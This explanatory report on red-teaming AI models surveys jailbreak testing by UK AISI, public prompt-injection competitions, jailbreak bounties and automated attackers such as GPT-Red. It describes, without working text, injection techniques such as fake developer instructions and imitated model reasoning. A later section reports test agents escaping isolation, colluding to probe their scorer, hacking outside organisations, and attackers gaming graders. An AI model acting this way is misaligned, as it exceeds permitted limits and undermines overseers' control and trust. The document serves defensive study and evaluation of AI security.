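This is OpenAI's account of its own improvement, but UK AISI has reported a similar trend. It compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that an expert needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. The UK government says the time rose from minutes to several hours. If the older system took ten minutes, the newer one would have taken just under seven hours. That is a large improvement, but one expert can still find a universal jailbreak within a working day.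 UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

The improvement also hasn't carried over fully to other harms. The Decoder reports that in 2026 UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. The security firm Penligent writes that, according to OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

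### Would an outsider have found the same attacks?

OpenAI points out that real attackers can't read its monitors' reasoning or switch off its account bans, so some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for them to find. That's a fair point about how hard it is to discover a jailbreak, but it matters less once the jailbreak exists, because someone who copies a finished one from a forum doesn't have to repeat the failed attempts that triggered the safeguards.

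Bans also work less well against an attacker with many accounts, such as the people who tried to copy Gemini. They don't stop attackers from using settings that let material through without triggering moderation, because that use wouldn't be flagged.

Findings made with privileged access are therefore good evidence that a weakness exists, but they don't reliably indicate how soon a criminal would find it. A developer could test how hard a jailbreak is to find by giving the finished product, with account bans enabled, to skilled testers who know nothing about its internals. If they fail, the developer could give them the expert team's jailbreak to test how hard it is to use from an ordinary account. OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison for UK AISI's findings.

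Even with deep access, a small team will think of only so many attacks, so a developer may also want to know what several hundred strangers would try.

### Two public competitions

The company Gray Swan runs competitions in which anyone can attack AI agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model each agent used. The 44 scenarios used simulated tools. In one, the participant had to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Gray Swan offered $171,800 in prizes for the number of successful attacks, speed and being the first to break a target. Automated judges scored the attacks, and experts from the UK and US government institutes settled appeals.

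The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them (about 3.4%) succeeded. The average success rate per session was higher, at 12.7%, presumably because one session could contain many attempts. Hidden instructions in outside data worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests to the agent.

Zou and colleagues describe several methods that kept working. Attackers disguised their text as new instructions from the developer, imitated the model's reasoning so that the model appeared to have already approved the request, or pretended that a new session had begun under different rules. All exploit the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data.

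*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Gray Swan's next large competition, which was narrower and harder. Participants could attack only through instructions hidden in outside data, and the agent's final reply usually had to conceal what it had done. In one scenario, the attack had to make an email assistant mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary for the user. Over three weeks, 464 participants competing for $40,000 made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

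Every model failed at least some of the time, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (The results exclude four other scenarios from a preliminary round.) Agents that used tools such as shops or home controls were easier to hijack (4.8% on average) than coding agents (2.5%).

These rates don't show how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could read the conversation and knew the exact action they had to make the agent take, advantages a real attacker usually lacks, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound. But the agent had only one turn, so the competition didn't cover attacks that build up over several turns. Participants also submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and any success among the rest counted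 as a failure.

The fall in rates between the competitions also does not mean that agents became safer. The models were different, the later attackers had to hide their work, and the two papers calculated their rates differently.

#### What transferred between models

After the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. But none of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues had found the same asymmetry a year earlier.

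One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The participant presented the conversation as a simulation and supplied a fake control panel for it. Three of the other four groups of this kind also came from one person each, so a few skilled people found many of the attacks worth finding.

The asymmetry is a reason for testers to practise on a strong model. If an attack beats that model, other developers probably need to hear about it too. The asymmetry is also mildly reassuring about outsiders, because a criminal who practises on an open-weight model at home to avoid bans may develop attacks that fail against the best-defended products.

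Forty-four attacks is a small sample, though. Participants could also adapt a successful method from one model to others during the competition, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they were.

#### Whether capable models were more robust

Within the Claude family, larger models were harder to attack. Attacks succeeded less often against Opus 4.5 than against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%), and most often against the smallest, Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). Across companies, the link between capability and robustness was weak. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between a model's science score and the rate at which attacks succeeded. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about three times in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and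 4.8% of the time against Kimi.

The 2025 results were similar. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes UK AISI's explanation that differences in safeguards usually come from how much effort and money a company has put into them. Customers therefore can't assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to hijack.

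CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions for this sort of comparison, because many models now resist the known attacks in fixed benchmarks. A competition's results lose this advantage as the tested models age. Anthropic has released several models since Opus 4.5, so Gray Swan plans to hold new rounds every quarter.

### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

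For its first bounty on Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and asked them to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer every one in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, an average of about 16 hours each.

Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public in February 2025. HackerOne hosted it and published the results in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. In more than 300,000 chats, 339 participants tried to get through eight levels. Four teams shared $55,000. One had a universal jailbreak, another had a nearly universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic later counted one universal jailbreak against this generation of classifiers, presumably the one from this challenge.

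Anthropic then invited researchers to attack an updated version before deploying it, so that a successful attack would harm nobody. The newest design, which uses the combined classifier, has performed better. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives the current terms of a permanent programme that pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biological questions. Anthropic chooses the participants, shows them the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and gives them free access to its latest, most advanced model with the same classifiers that customers face.

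OpenAI has run similar bounties. The first, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), opened in July 2025 and sought one prompt that would make ChatGPT Agent answer ten biological and chemical questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) came next and offered $25,000 to the first person to do this with GPT-5, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and kept the top prize at $25,000. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, raised the main prize to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6, which became the only model in scope at the end of that month.

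In the July announcement, OpenAI doesn't give the number of participants or say whether anyone won an earlier round. A higher prize could mean that nobody had won, or that OpenAI wanted better applicants, so outsiders can't use the size of the prize to judge how strong the safeguards are.

OpenAI's public programme excludes most jailbreaks but accepts reports of agent hijacking if the attack works at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent would only just have qualified. An injection that works only occasionally wouldn't, although a criminal could still profit from it. The threshold saves OpenAI from checking a lot of unreliable reports, but it also discourages researchers from looking for an important kind of attack.

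#### A narrow bypass of Claude Fable 5

Developers look for universal jailbreaks because these do the most damage, but the most disruptive finding of 2026 was much smaller. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with unusually strict safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone and restored it on 1 July.

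Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but comparing the output with what weaker models can do is the right way to test whether an attacker gained anything. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

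As of 30 June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Narrower ones were easier to find. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the author's company, 0DIN, tried its collection of known jailbreaks on the model and that 11 worked on the first day, down from 91 on the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The company has an interest in publicising such counts, and they don't measure how much harm each jailbreak allowed.

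Anthropic now also accepts reports of hacking-related jailbreaks through HackerOne. It has published lists of the requests that Fable 5's classifiers should block and allow, which should help testers tell a jailbreak from an answer Claude was supposed to give.

### Choosing between a team, a competition and a bounty

The three arrangements suit different purposes. The table compares them using the cases above.

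| | Expert team with deep access | Public competition | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Months of specialists' time, plus the developer's engineers | $40,000 to $171,800 in prizes, plus the platform and judging | Up to $35,000 or $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, plus staff to check reports |
| Coverage | One developer's safeguards, layer by layer | Many models in the same prepared scenarios | One type of harm, usually on one developer's newest model |
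| Incentive | Find causes and get them fixed | Succeed often and quickly | Achieve one complete success |
| Tends to miss | Ideas and languages the team doesn't know | Slow attacks, and flaws in the real product | Partial weaknesses, and anything outside the rules |

Competitions attract many people cheaply. Both of Gray Swan's offered about $86 in prizes per participant. But basing prizes on the number of successes rewards people for reusing one good method, which may be why success counts for some models jumped once somebody found a template that worked widely. An organiser who wants variety could pay more for the first attack of each kind and little for repeats.

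Bounties cost companies little when nobody wins, but they can also pay participants little for their time. If participants put in 3,000 hours, as they did in Anthropic's first bounty, and one of them wins $35,000, the group earns less than $12 an hour. People with other well-paid work may not apply, and participants who get halfway may give up without reporting anything. Both companies reduce this problem by paying for partial results, but at their own discretion. Ordinary software flaws can pay much better. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI will pay up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding in its main bounty programme. That is over three times its jailbreak prize, so somebody with both skills has good reason to look for software flaws first.

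Expert teams cost the most per person but are the most likely to explain why an attack works. UK AISI could trace a failure to a particular layer, whereas a competition mainly gives developers many successful prompts to analyse. An expert team's blind spots are harder to see. For instance, most testing of language models is still in English, although prompts in a rarer language helped Microsoft's testers attack one product.

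A developer with a new safeguard should have an expert team test it first, while the design can still change, and open a bounty when the team stops finding easy ways to break it. Competitions are more useful to customers and governments, who need to compare companies.

### Whether testing models neglects the system

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI red teaming has become too narrow. Red teaming began with war games in the Prussian army, as a way to challenge a plan before anyone relied on it. They say AI companies mostly search finished models for bad outputs and pay too little attention to how people, software and organisations interact with the model. They propose both micro-level red teaming, which examines the model, and macro-level red teaming, which follows the system through seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement.

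In Gray Swan's competitions, the agents worked in simulated or specially built environments, so nobody could find a mistake in a real company's permissions. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty sends software flaws to a separate reporting channel, so a researcher who finds half of an attack chain in the model and half in the software would have to split the report or persuade one team to look at both. OpenAI has partly dealt with this problem by having the teams from its safety and security programmes review submissions together.

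Some of the narrowness is deliberate. Gray Swan could compare 13 models only because it gave them the same tasks, and a bounty needs rules that define what counts as a win. These methods do harm if a company treats a good result as proof that its whole product is secure.

The criticism applies less to UK AISI's work with OpenAI. UK AISI tested prototypes as well as released products. It also tested the whole system and so found the unmoderated routes, which a study of the model alone would probably have missed. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent likewise combined software flaws with a hijacking.

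Some of the macro-level questions would not uncover attacks. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to ask at the start whether a problem needs AI and what its sponsors hope to gain. Those are sensible questions for a company's management, but a team with two weeks to find new attacks can't do much with the answers.

Their case is much stronger at the design stage, where they want red teams to look for unexpected interactions between components. With the email assistant, for example, a tester could spend a month finding prompts that make it forward private mail, and the developer could spend another month training it to resist them. A reviewer who saw the design first could ask why an assistant that reads strangers' messages needs to be able to send mail without the user's approval.

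## Automating the search for new attacks

Google's testers found the first successful prompt injections against its Gemini model by hand. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that the testers couldn't keep working this way because the model's responses varied from one attempt to the next and new versions arrived too quickly. Google therefore built programs that write attacks, try them and improve them.

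Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe the loop that most such programs share:

1. An attacker, usually a language model, proposes some inputs.
2. The target system responds, and a scorer grades each response.
3. The program keeps the most promising inputs.
4. The attacker uses the grades to write new inputs, and the loop starts again.

To test whether an attack has hijacked an email assistant, the scorer can be a few lines of code that check whether the assistant sent mail to the attacker's address. Jailbreaks are harder to score because another model usually has to judge whether the answer is harmful.

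### Replaying known techniques

Many automated tools don't look for new techniques. PyRIT, a toolkit from Microsoft's AI red team, helps testers run known ones at scale. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) explain in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that the tester chooses an attack strategy, converters that rewrite the prompt (by translating or encoding it, for example) and a scorer. With 20 known attacks, 10 converters and 50 forbidden requests, a tester could make 10,000 attempts without inventing a new technique.

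Replaying known attacks is a good way to check whether an old weakness has returned in a new version of a model. It can also turn up new wordings, new targets and new combinations. PyRIT also includes Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which a model writes several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and develops the others. TAP is a search because what it tries next depends on how the target responded.

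Dreadnode, the company where Dheekonda and colleagues work, built an agent that takes a goal described in ordinary language and chooses among more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of rewriting a prompt. Its attacks succeeded about 85% of the time against Meta's Llama Scout model. The most severe finding came from a technique already in PyRIT, in which the model takes on the role of a safety researcher. The agent may save testers a lot of work, as Dreadnode claims, but this result provides little evidence about whether it can discover anything new.

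Replaying fixed attacks can also make a model look much safer than it is. When Nasr and colleagues tried a fixed attack from the AgentDojo benchmark on GPT-5 Mini, it never worked. Their search program hijacked the same model in 75% of scenarios, typically using about 58 queries when it succeeded.

### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

The automated attacker that OpenAI described in December 2025 learns from its results. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many things and training makes the ones that earned a reward more likely. The process for the Atlas browser agent works like this:

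1. The attacker, a frontier language model, gets a harmful goal, such as making the agent send an email or a bank transfer.
2. While it is still reasoning, it drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator.
3. The simulator runs the agent as if it had come across the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection and runs the simulation again, usually several times.
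5. The attacker commits to a final attack, and its success or failure feeds into the attacker's training.
6. OpenAI trains new versions of the Atlas agent to resist the attacks that currently work, and the search continues against them.

The reward in step 5 is sparse: most attempts earn nothing. In OpenAI's demonstration, the agent had to read the planted email, write the user's resignation letter and send it to the right person. An attack that fails at the last step earns no more than one the agent ignores from the start. OpenAI reports attacks that unfold over tens or even hundreds of steps. If an agent had a 90% chance of following the attacker at each of 20 steps, it would complete all of them only about 12% of the time.

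The simulator's record makes up for some of this. An attacker who learns only that an injection failed can't tell whether the agent overlooked it, recognised it as an attack, or began to follow it and then stopped, and each case calls for a different revision. OpenAI's own attacker has an advantage over criminals because OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders. OpenAI also knows how its defences work and has far more computing power than most attackers.

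#### Whether retraining works

OpenAI gave the retrained agent to all Atlas users and used the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions the agent receives. It didn't publish attack success rates before and after the update. Google published such rates for Gemini, and they show how easily a developer could misjudge this kind of retraining.

Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked against earlier versions, paired with safe responses. They then replayed a large set of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But when they ran the search again, this time against Gemini 2.5 itself, the results were much worse:

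| Goal and search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a passport number by email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Steal it through a calendar event, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Steal it by email, adding random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Steal it through a calendar event, adding random tokens | 98.6% | 0% |

The retraining had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain part of the difference between the first two rows. The success rate fell by an average of about 47 percentage points across these tests and two others. The retraining helped, but a team that only replayed its old attacks would have thought the calendar tool was fairly safe.

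Google got a much better result by combining retraining with a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. This cut the 94.6% to 6.2%. The drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, such as when it books a flight for them.

#### Were the attacks new?

OpenAI claims that its attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. It published one example and no supporting data. To check the claim, an outsider would need:

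- a description of each strategy, detailed enough to compare with earlier attacks but without the working text;
- a record of everything the human testers tried, including failures, with the hours they spent and the access they had;
- the outside reports that OpenAI searched, and the date of the search;
- the judgement of people who compared the strategies without knowing which came from the machine;
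- the success rate of each strategy over repeated attempts.

The second item matters most. If the human testers couldn't see the agent's reasoning, or had only a few days, the machine might have found more strategies only because it had better conditions. OpenAI could publish most of this once it had fixed the weaknesses.

There is some reason to doubt that automated search finds completely new strategies. Nasr and colleagues briefly looked through the attacks their own search produced and saw encodings, foreign languages, fake system logs and other disguises, but noticed no completely new strategy. Their program mostly prompted an existing model, so OpenAI's trained attacker may have been better at finding new strategies.

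### Why success alone produces copies

Suppose an attacker has found two ways to hijack the email assistant. A fake calendar notice works 90% of the time, and a fake error message works 60% of the time. If it uses each half the time, its average reward is 0.75, compared with 0.9 if it uses only the calendar notice. Training therefore pushes it towards sending the calendar notice every time, although the developer would learn more from seeing both.

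One remedy is to reward an attack for being different as well:

score = S + λD

S is the attack's chance of success. D measures how much the attack differs from the most similar earlier one, ranging from 0 for an exact copy to 1 for something unrelated. λ sets how much weight D gets. The table uses invented numbers to compare three candidate attacks after the attacker has used the calendar notice.

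| Candidate | S | D | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded calendar notice | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Fake error message | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 2.70 |
| Random text | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The near-copy scores highest if difference has no weight, and random text does if the weight is too high, even though random text never hijacks anything. The error message scores highest only if λ is between about 0.46 and 2, and a developer wouldn't know that range in advance.

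#### OpenAI's work in 2024

OpenAI had studied this problem a year before it described the Atlas attacker. In a post about the research, OpenAI wrote that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first had a language model write many different goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. They then trained an attacker to pursue each goal several times in a row, and rewarded it for succeeding in a different way each time.

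Beutel and colleagues multiplied the parts of the reward instead of adding them. In the example above, S × D gives 0.045 for the reworded notice, 0.42 for the error message and 0 for the random text, so the error message scores highest without anyone choosing λ. Their full formula also rewarded the attacker for staying close to an example of the goal. It penalised long attacks because the attacker could otherwise make its attacks look different by padding them with arbitrary text.

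The method was tested in attempts to jailbreak GPT-4 Turbo. The diversity scores measure how much the attacks differ in wording and are close to 0 when the attacks are nearly identical.

| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model, with no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Training for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

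The full method produced much more varied attacks, but they succeeded somewhat less often. By the goal-specific tests, only about 3% succeeded, because the attacker mostly pursued whatever a general filter for harmful content would flag rather than its assigned goals. Results also varied a lot between training runs.

Diversity scores are a poor guide to whether an attack is new. Beutel and colleagues found that the attacks from a rival method looked fairly uniform to a human reader even though the method's diversity score seemed high. Translating an attack into another language might also raise its score without changing the weakness it exploits. A score could also miss a new attack. ZombieAgent got past OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak, but a comparison of wording might have rated it a near-copy because only its last step was different. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewarding an attacker for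 producing attacks unlike its past ones encourages diversity at first but works less well as training goes on.

### The methods of 2026

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's newest published attacker. It starts from GPT-5.5 and trains against several defending models that are also learning. The attacker earns a reward for a valid hijacking, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another.

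In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow group of strategies, much as attackers had in 2024. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick worked on all of them. In one test, an early version trained against nine models. Attacks developed for one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring its attacks to each model's weaknesses. This approach requires no formula for diversity, but a company with only one model to protect would find it hard to copy because it depends on having models that fail in different ways.

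#### Getting the first success

Sparse rewards are still a problem for attackers trained against strong models. *PISmith* (2026) trains an attacker to defeat defences against prompt injection, with a reward of 1 if the injection achieves its goal and 0 otherwise. The paper also examines the limits of GRPO, a common training method that compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces the ones that did better than average. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, and the attacker learns nothing.

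When the target is strong, all the attempts in a group will often fail. Suppose the attacker makes attempts in groups of 32, as in one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, only about 3% of groups will contain a success, compared with about 81% if the chance is 5%.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) therefore trains the attacker on a series of targets, so that it may already succeed occasionally when it reaches the hardest one. GPT-Red's training has a similar effect because the defenders improve along with the attacker. Another approach is to give credit for partial success. In Google's version of TAP, an attack scored better the closer the model's response came to the exact command the attacker wanted, even if the response left out the private data.

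An outside attacker would find some of these rewards hard to copy. *Learning to Inject* (2026) notes that an attacker can often see whether the agent carried out the injected action, but usually can't see whether it also finished the user's task. A developer can see both, which helps in finding realistic attacks because a user is more likely to notice a hijacking if their task never gets done.

#### One of GPT-Red's discoveries

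Wallace and colleagues describe one of GPT-Red's attacks in enough detail to check whether it was new. The injected text imitates the agent's own reasoning, so the agent treats the attacker's instructions as decisions it has already made. The researchers call the attack independently novel when it was discovered, but acknowledge that another research group found it at about the same time.

People were already imitating models' reasoning in Gray Swan's competition in spring 2025, so the weakness was public before GPT-Red found its version, which may well have been a new technique. That version was still worth finding, because GPT-5.1 resisted attacks of this kind only 5.2% of the time. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted them 95.9% of the time.

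GPT-Red also succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts to hijack GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a later Gray Swan competition. This is a stronger test than replaying old attacks, because GPT-Red could try new ones and revise them. However, GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. Given Google's experience with the calendar, testing GPT-5.6 with an attacker trained against it would be more informative.

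### Machines compared with people

In one of the most careful comparisons, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues' attacks, some automated and some by people, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For the human attacks, they held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

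People and the search program attacked the same 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. The program, limited to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them might attempt a scenario that the program tried only once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the program did.

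In 2025 the program was about as good as a strong individual but worse than a crowd. Its results varied a lot between runs, so Nasr and colleagues expected it to do better if they ran it several times on each scenario.

By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that models outperformed people at writing attacks in one setting. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from Gray Swan's later competition, removed the attacks that people had written and had models write new ones. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it first. It did better when it could test its attacks on the target, and GPT-Red did best. The paper shows these results only in a chart, and OpenAI ran the test itself.

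Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it never would. In this test, the scenario supplied the goal and the place for the injection, whereas a person looking at a new product has to notice, for example, that calendar invitations reach the model. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent also depended on software flaws that GPT-Red's training, as OpenAI describes it, doesn't cover. GPT-Red has also had less training on jailbreaks, images and long conversations.

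#### Cost

Google's researchers spent less than $10 to create a highly successful attack against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prizes in Nasr and colleagues' competition came to $500 for each of its 40 challenges, not counting the cost of running the competition. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models and tasks were different and the competition produced many successful attacks per challenge. But at $10 a search, a developer can afford to repeat it for every new version of a model.

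Very few organisations could afford to train a specialised attacker on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-Red. OpenAI doesn't give the cost in dollars, but it used roughly as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent GPT-5 models. Most teams would do better to prompt an existing model to search, and spend what they save on people who can suggest where it should look. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red follows high-level strategic guidance well, so a person with a promising idea can leave the model to try hundreds of versions of it.

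### When the simulator is wrong

An automated attacker can only find weaknesses that its test environment contains. If that environment leaves out some of the product's safeguards, the search will produce attacks that fail on the actual product. Google and OpenAI both report testing models without the outer defences their customers get. The team can catch these false findings fairly easily by trying each attack on the product itself.

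A weakness that the simulator leaves out is harder to notice. EchoLeak, for example, would have failed in a simulator without the trusted Microsoft service that carried the data out, and the attacker would have learned to avoid such attacks. The team should therefore also try some of the rejected attacks on the real product, particularly those where the model followed the attack's instructions and only a later step failed.

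Attacks practiced in an imperfect simulator can still work on the real system. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practicing in a simulation, with a description of the system, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. MemGhost's attacker also trained on an imitation and worked on real agents.

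### When the attacker fools the scorer

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, including exploiting mistakes in the scoring. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker was supposed to make a model produce a particular phrase. It learned to raise its score by repeating the phrase many times in its own text, which made the model more likely to echo it, but the researchers learned nothing about the defence.

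In a subtler example from Wallace and colleagues, the system's rules banned a model from using unusual symbols, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as banned symbols and recorded a successful attack, although the model had probably done nothing wrong. A developer who retrained the model on this result might teach it to refuse ordinary requests from Chinese speakers.

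Developers can block the tricks they know about. GPT-Red gets no reward if it edits something a real attacker couldn't reach, such as a privileged file. OpenAI also rejects jailbreaks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, because the answer gives the attacker nothing new. But an attacker in training may keep finding new tricks, so somebody still has to read a sample of the successes. Nasr and colleagues checked all of theirs by hand.

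### When the tester leaves the test

A capable agent may also look outside the test for ways to influence its score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the scorer worked.

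The UK AISI case happened inside a simulation, so no outside system was at risk. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* describes tests of OpenAI's Astra model before its release, with its safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on a software supplier, which was outside the limits of the test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Testers often need to switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, but those safeguards might have stopped the attacks.

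The companies responded mainly by pausing work. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got past its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI announced a much wider pause on training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

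A team could include a human red team's rules of engagement in an automated tester's instructions, but it shouldn't rely on instructions or on a single barrier. The July agents broke into Hugging Face even though they were supposed to be isolated. An attacker that only writes injections for a simulated email assistant doesn't need an internet connection or real passwords. The team can keep the scorer on a machine the attacker can't reach, and have a person with the authority to stop the run watch the network traffic.

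## Measuring a finding and judging an empty search

A red team that reports an attack success rate of 20% tells the developer little unless it also describes the test. The attack may have worked in one attempt out of five, or at least once on a fifth of the forbidden requests after hundreds of tries at each. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a published comparison that treated these two kinds of figure as equivalent. One jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. A method that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

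### Settling the terms in advance

The team should settle five things before it starts, because it could otherwise adjust them afterwards to make the result look better. The table uses the email assistant as an example.

| What to fix | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The assistant sends a message from the inbox to an outside address | Testers might otherwise count any strange reply as a success |
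| Target version | The model, instructions and safeguards in use on a given date | An update halfway through would mix two products in one result |
| Attacker's access | Can send emails but can't see the assistant's reasoning | An attack that needs more access may be useless to an outsider |
| Number of attempts | 25 per task, each in a new session | More attempts raise the success rate without improving the attack |
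| Held-back tasks | Half of the user's tasks, picked at random and hidden from the people writing attacks | An attack may work only on the tasks its authors practised on |

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker access: white-box access, the model's output along with the probability it gave each possible token, and the output alone. They also give the attacker a large computing budget, because they want to know whether anyone could break a defence. A team that wants to know what criminals are likely to manage next month should set a more realistic budget.

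The team also needs a reliable way to tell when an attack has reached its goal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models. One method translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96% if every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% if another model had to judge the reply specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English.

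Errors like these matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly passes a share *f* of the failures. Chouldechova and colleagues show that an attack with a true success rate of *a* will then score, on average,

measured rate = t·a + f·(1 − a)

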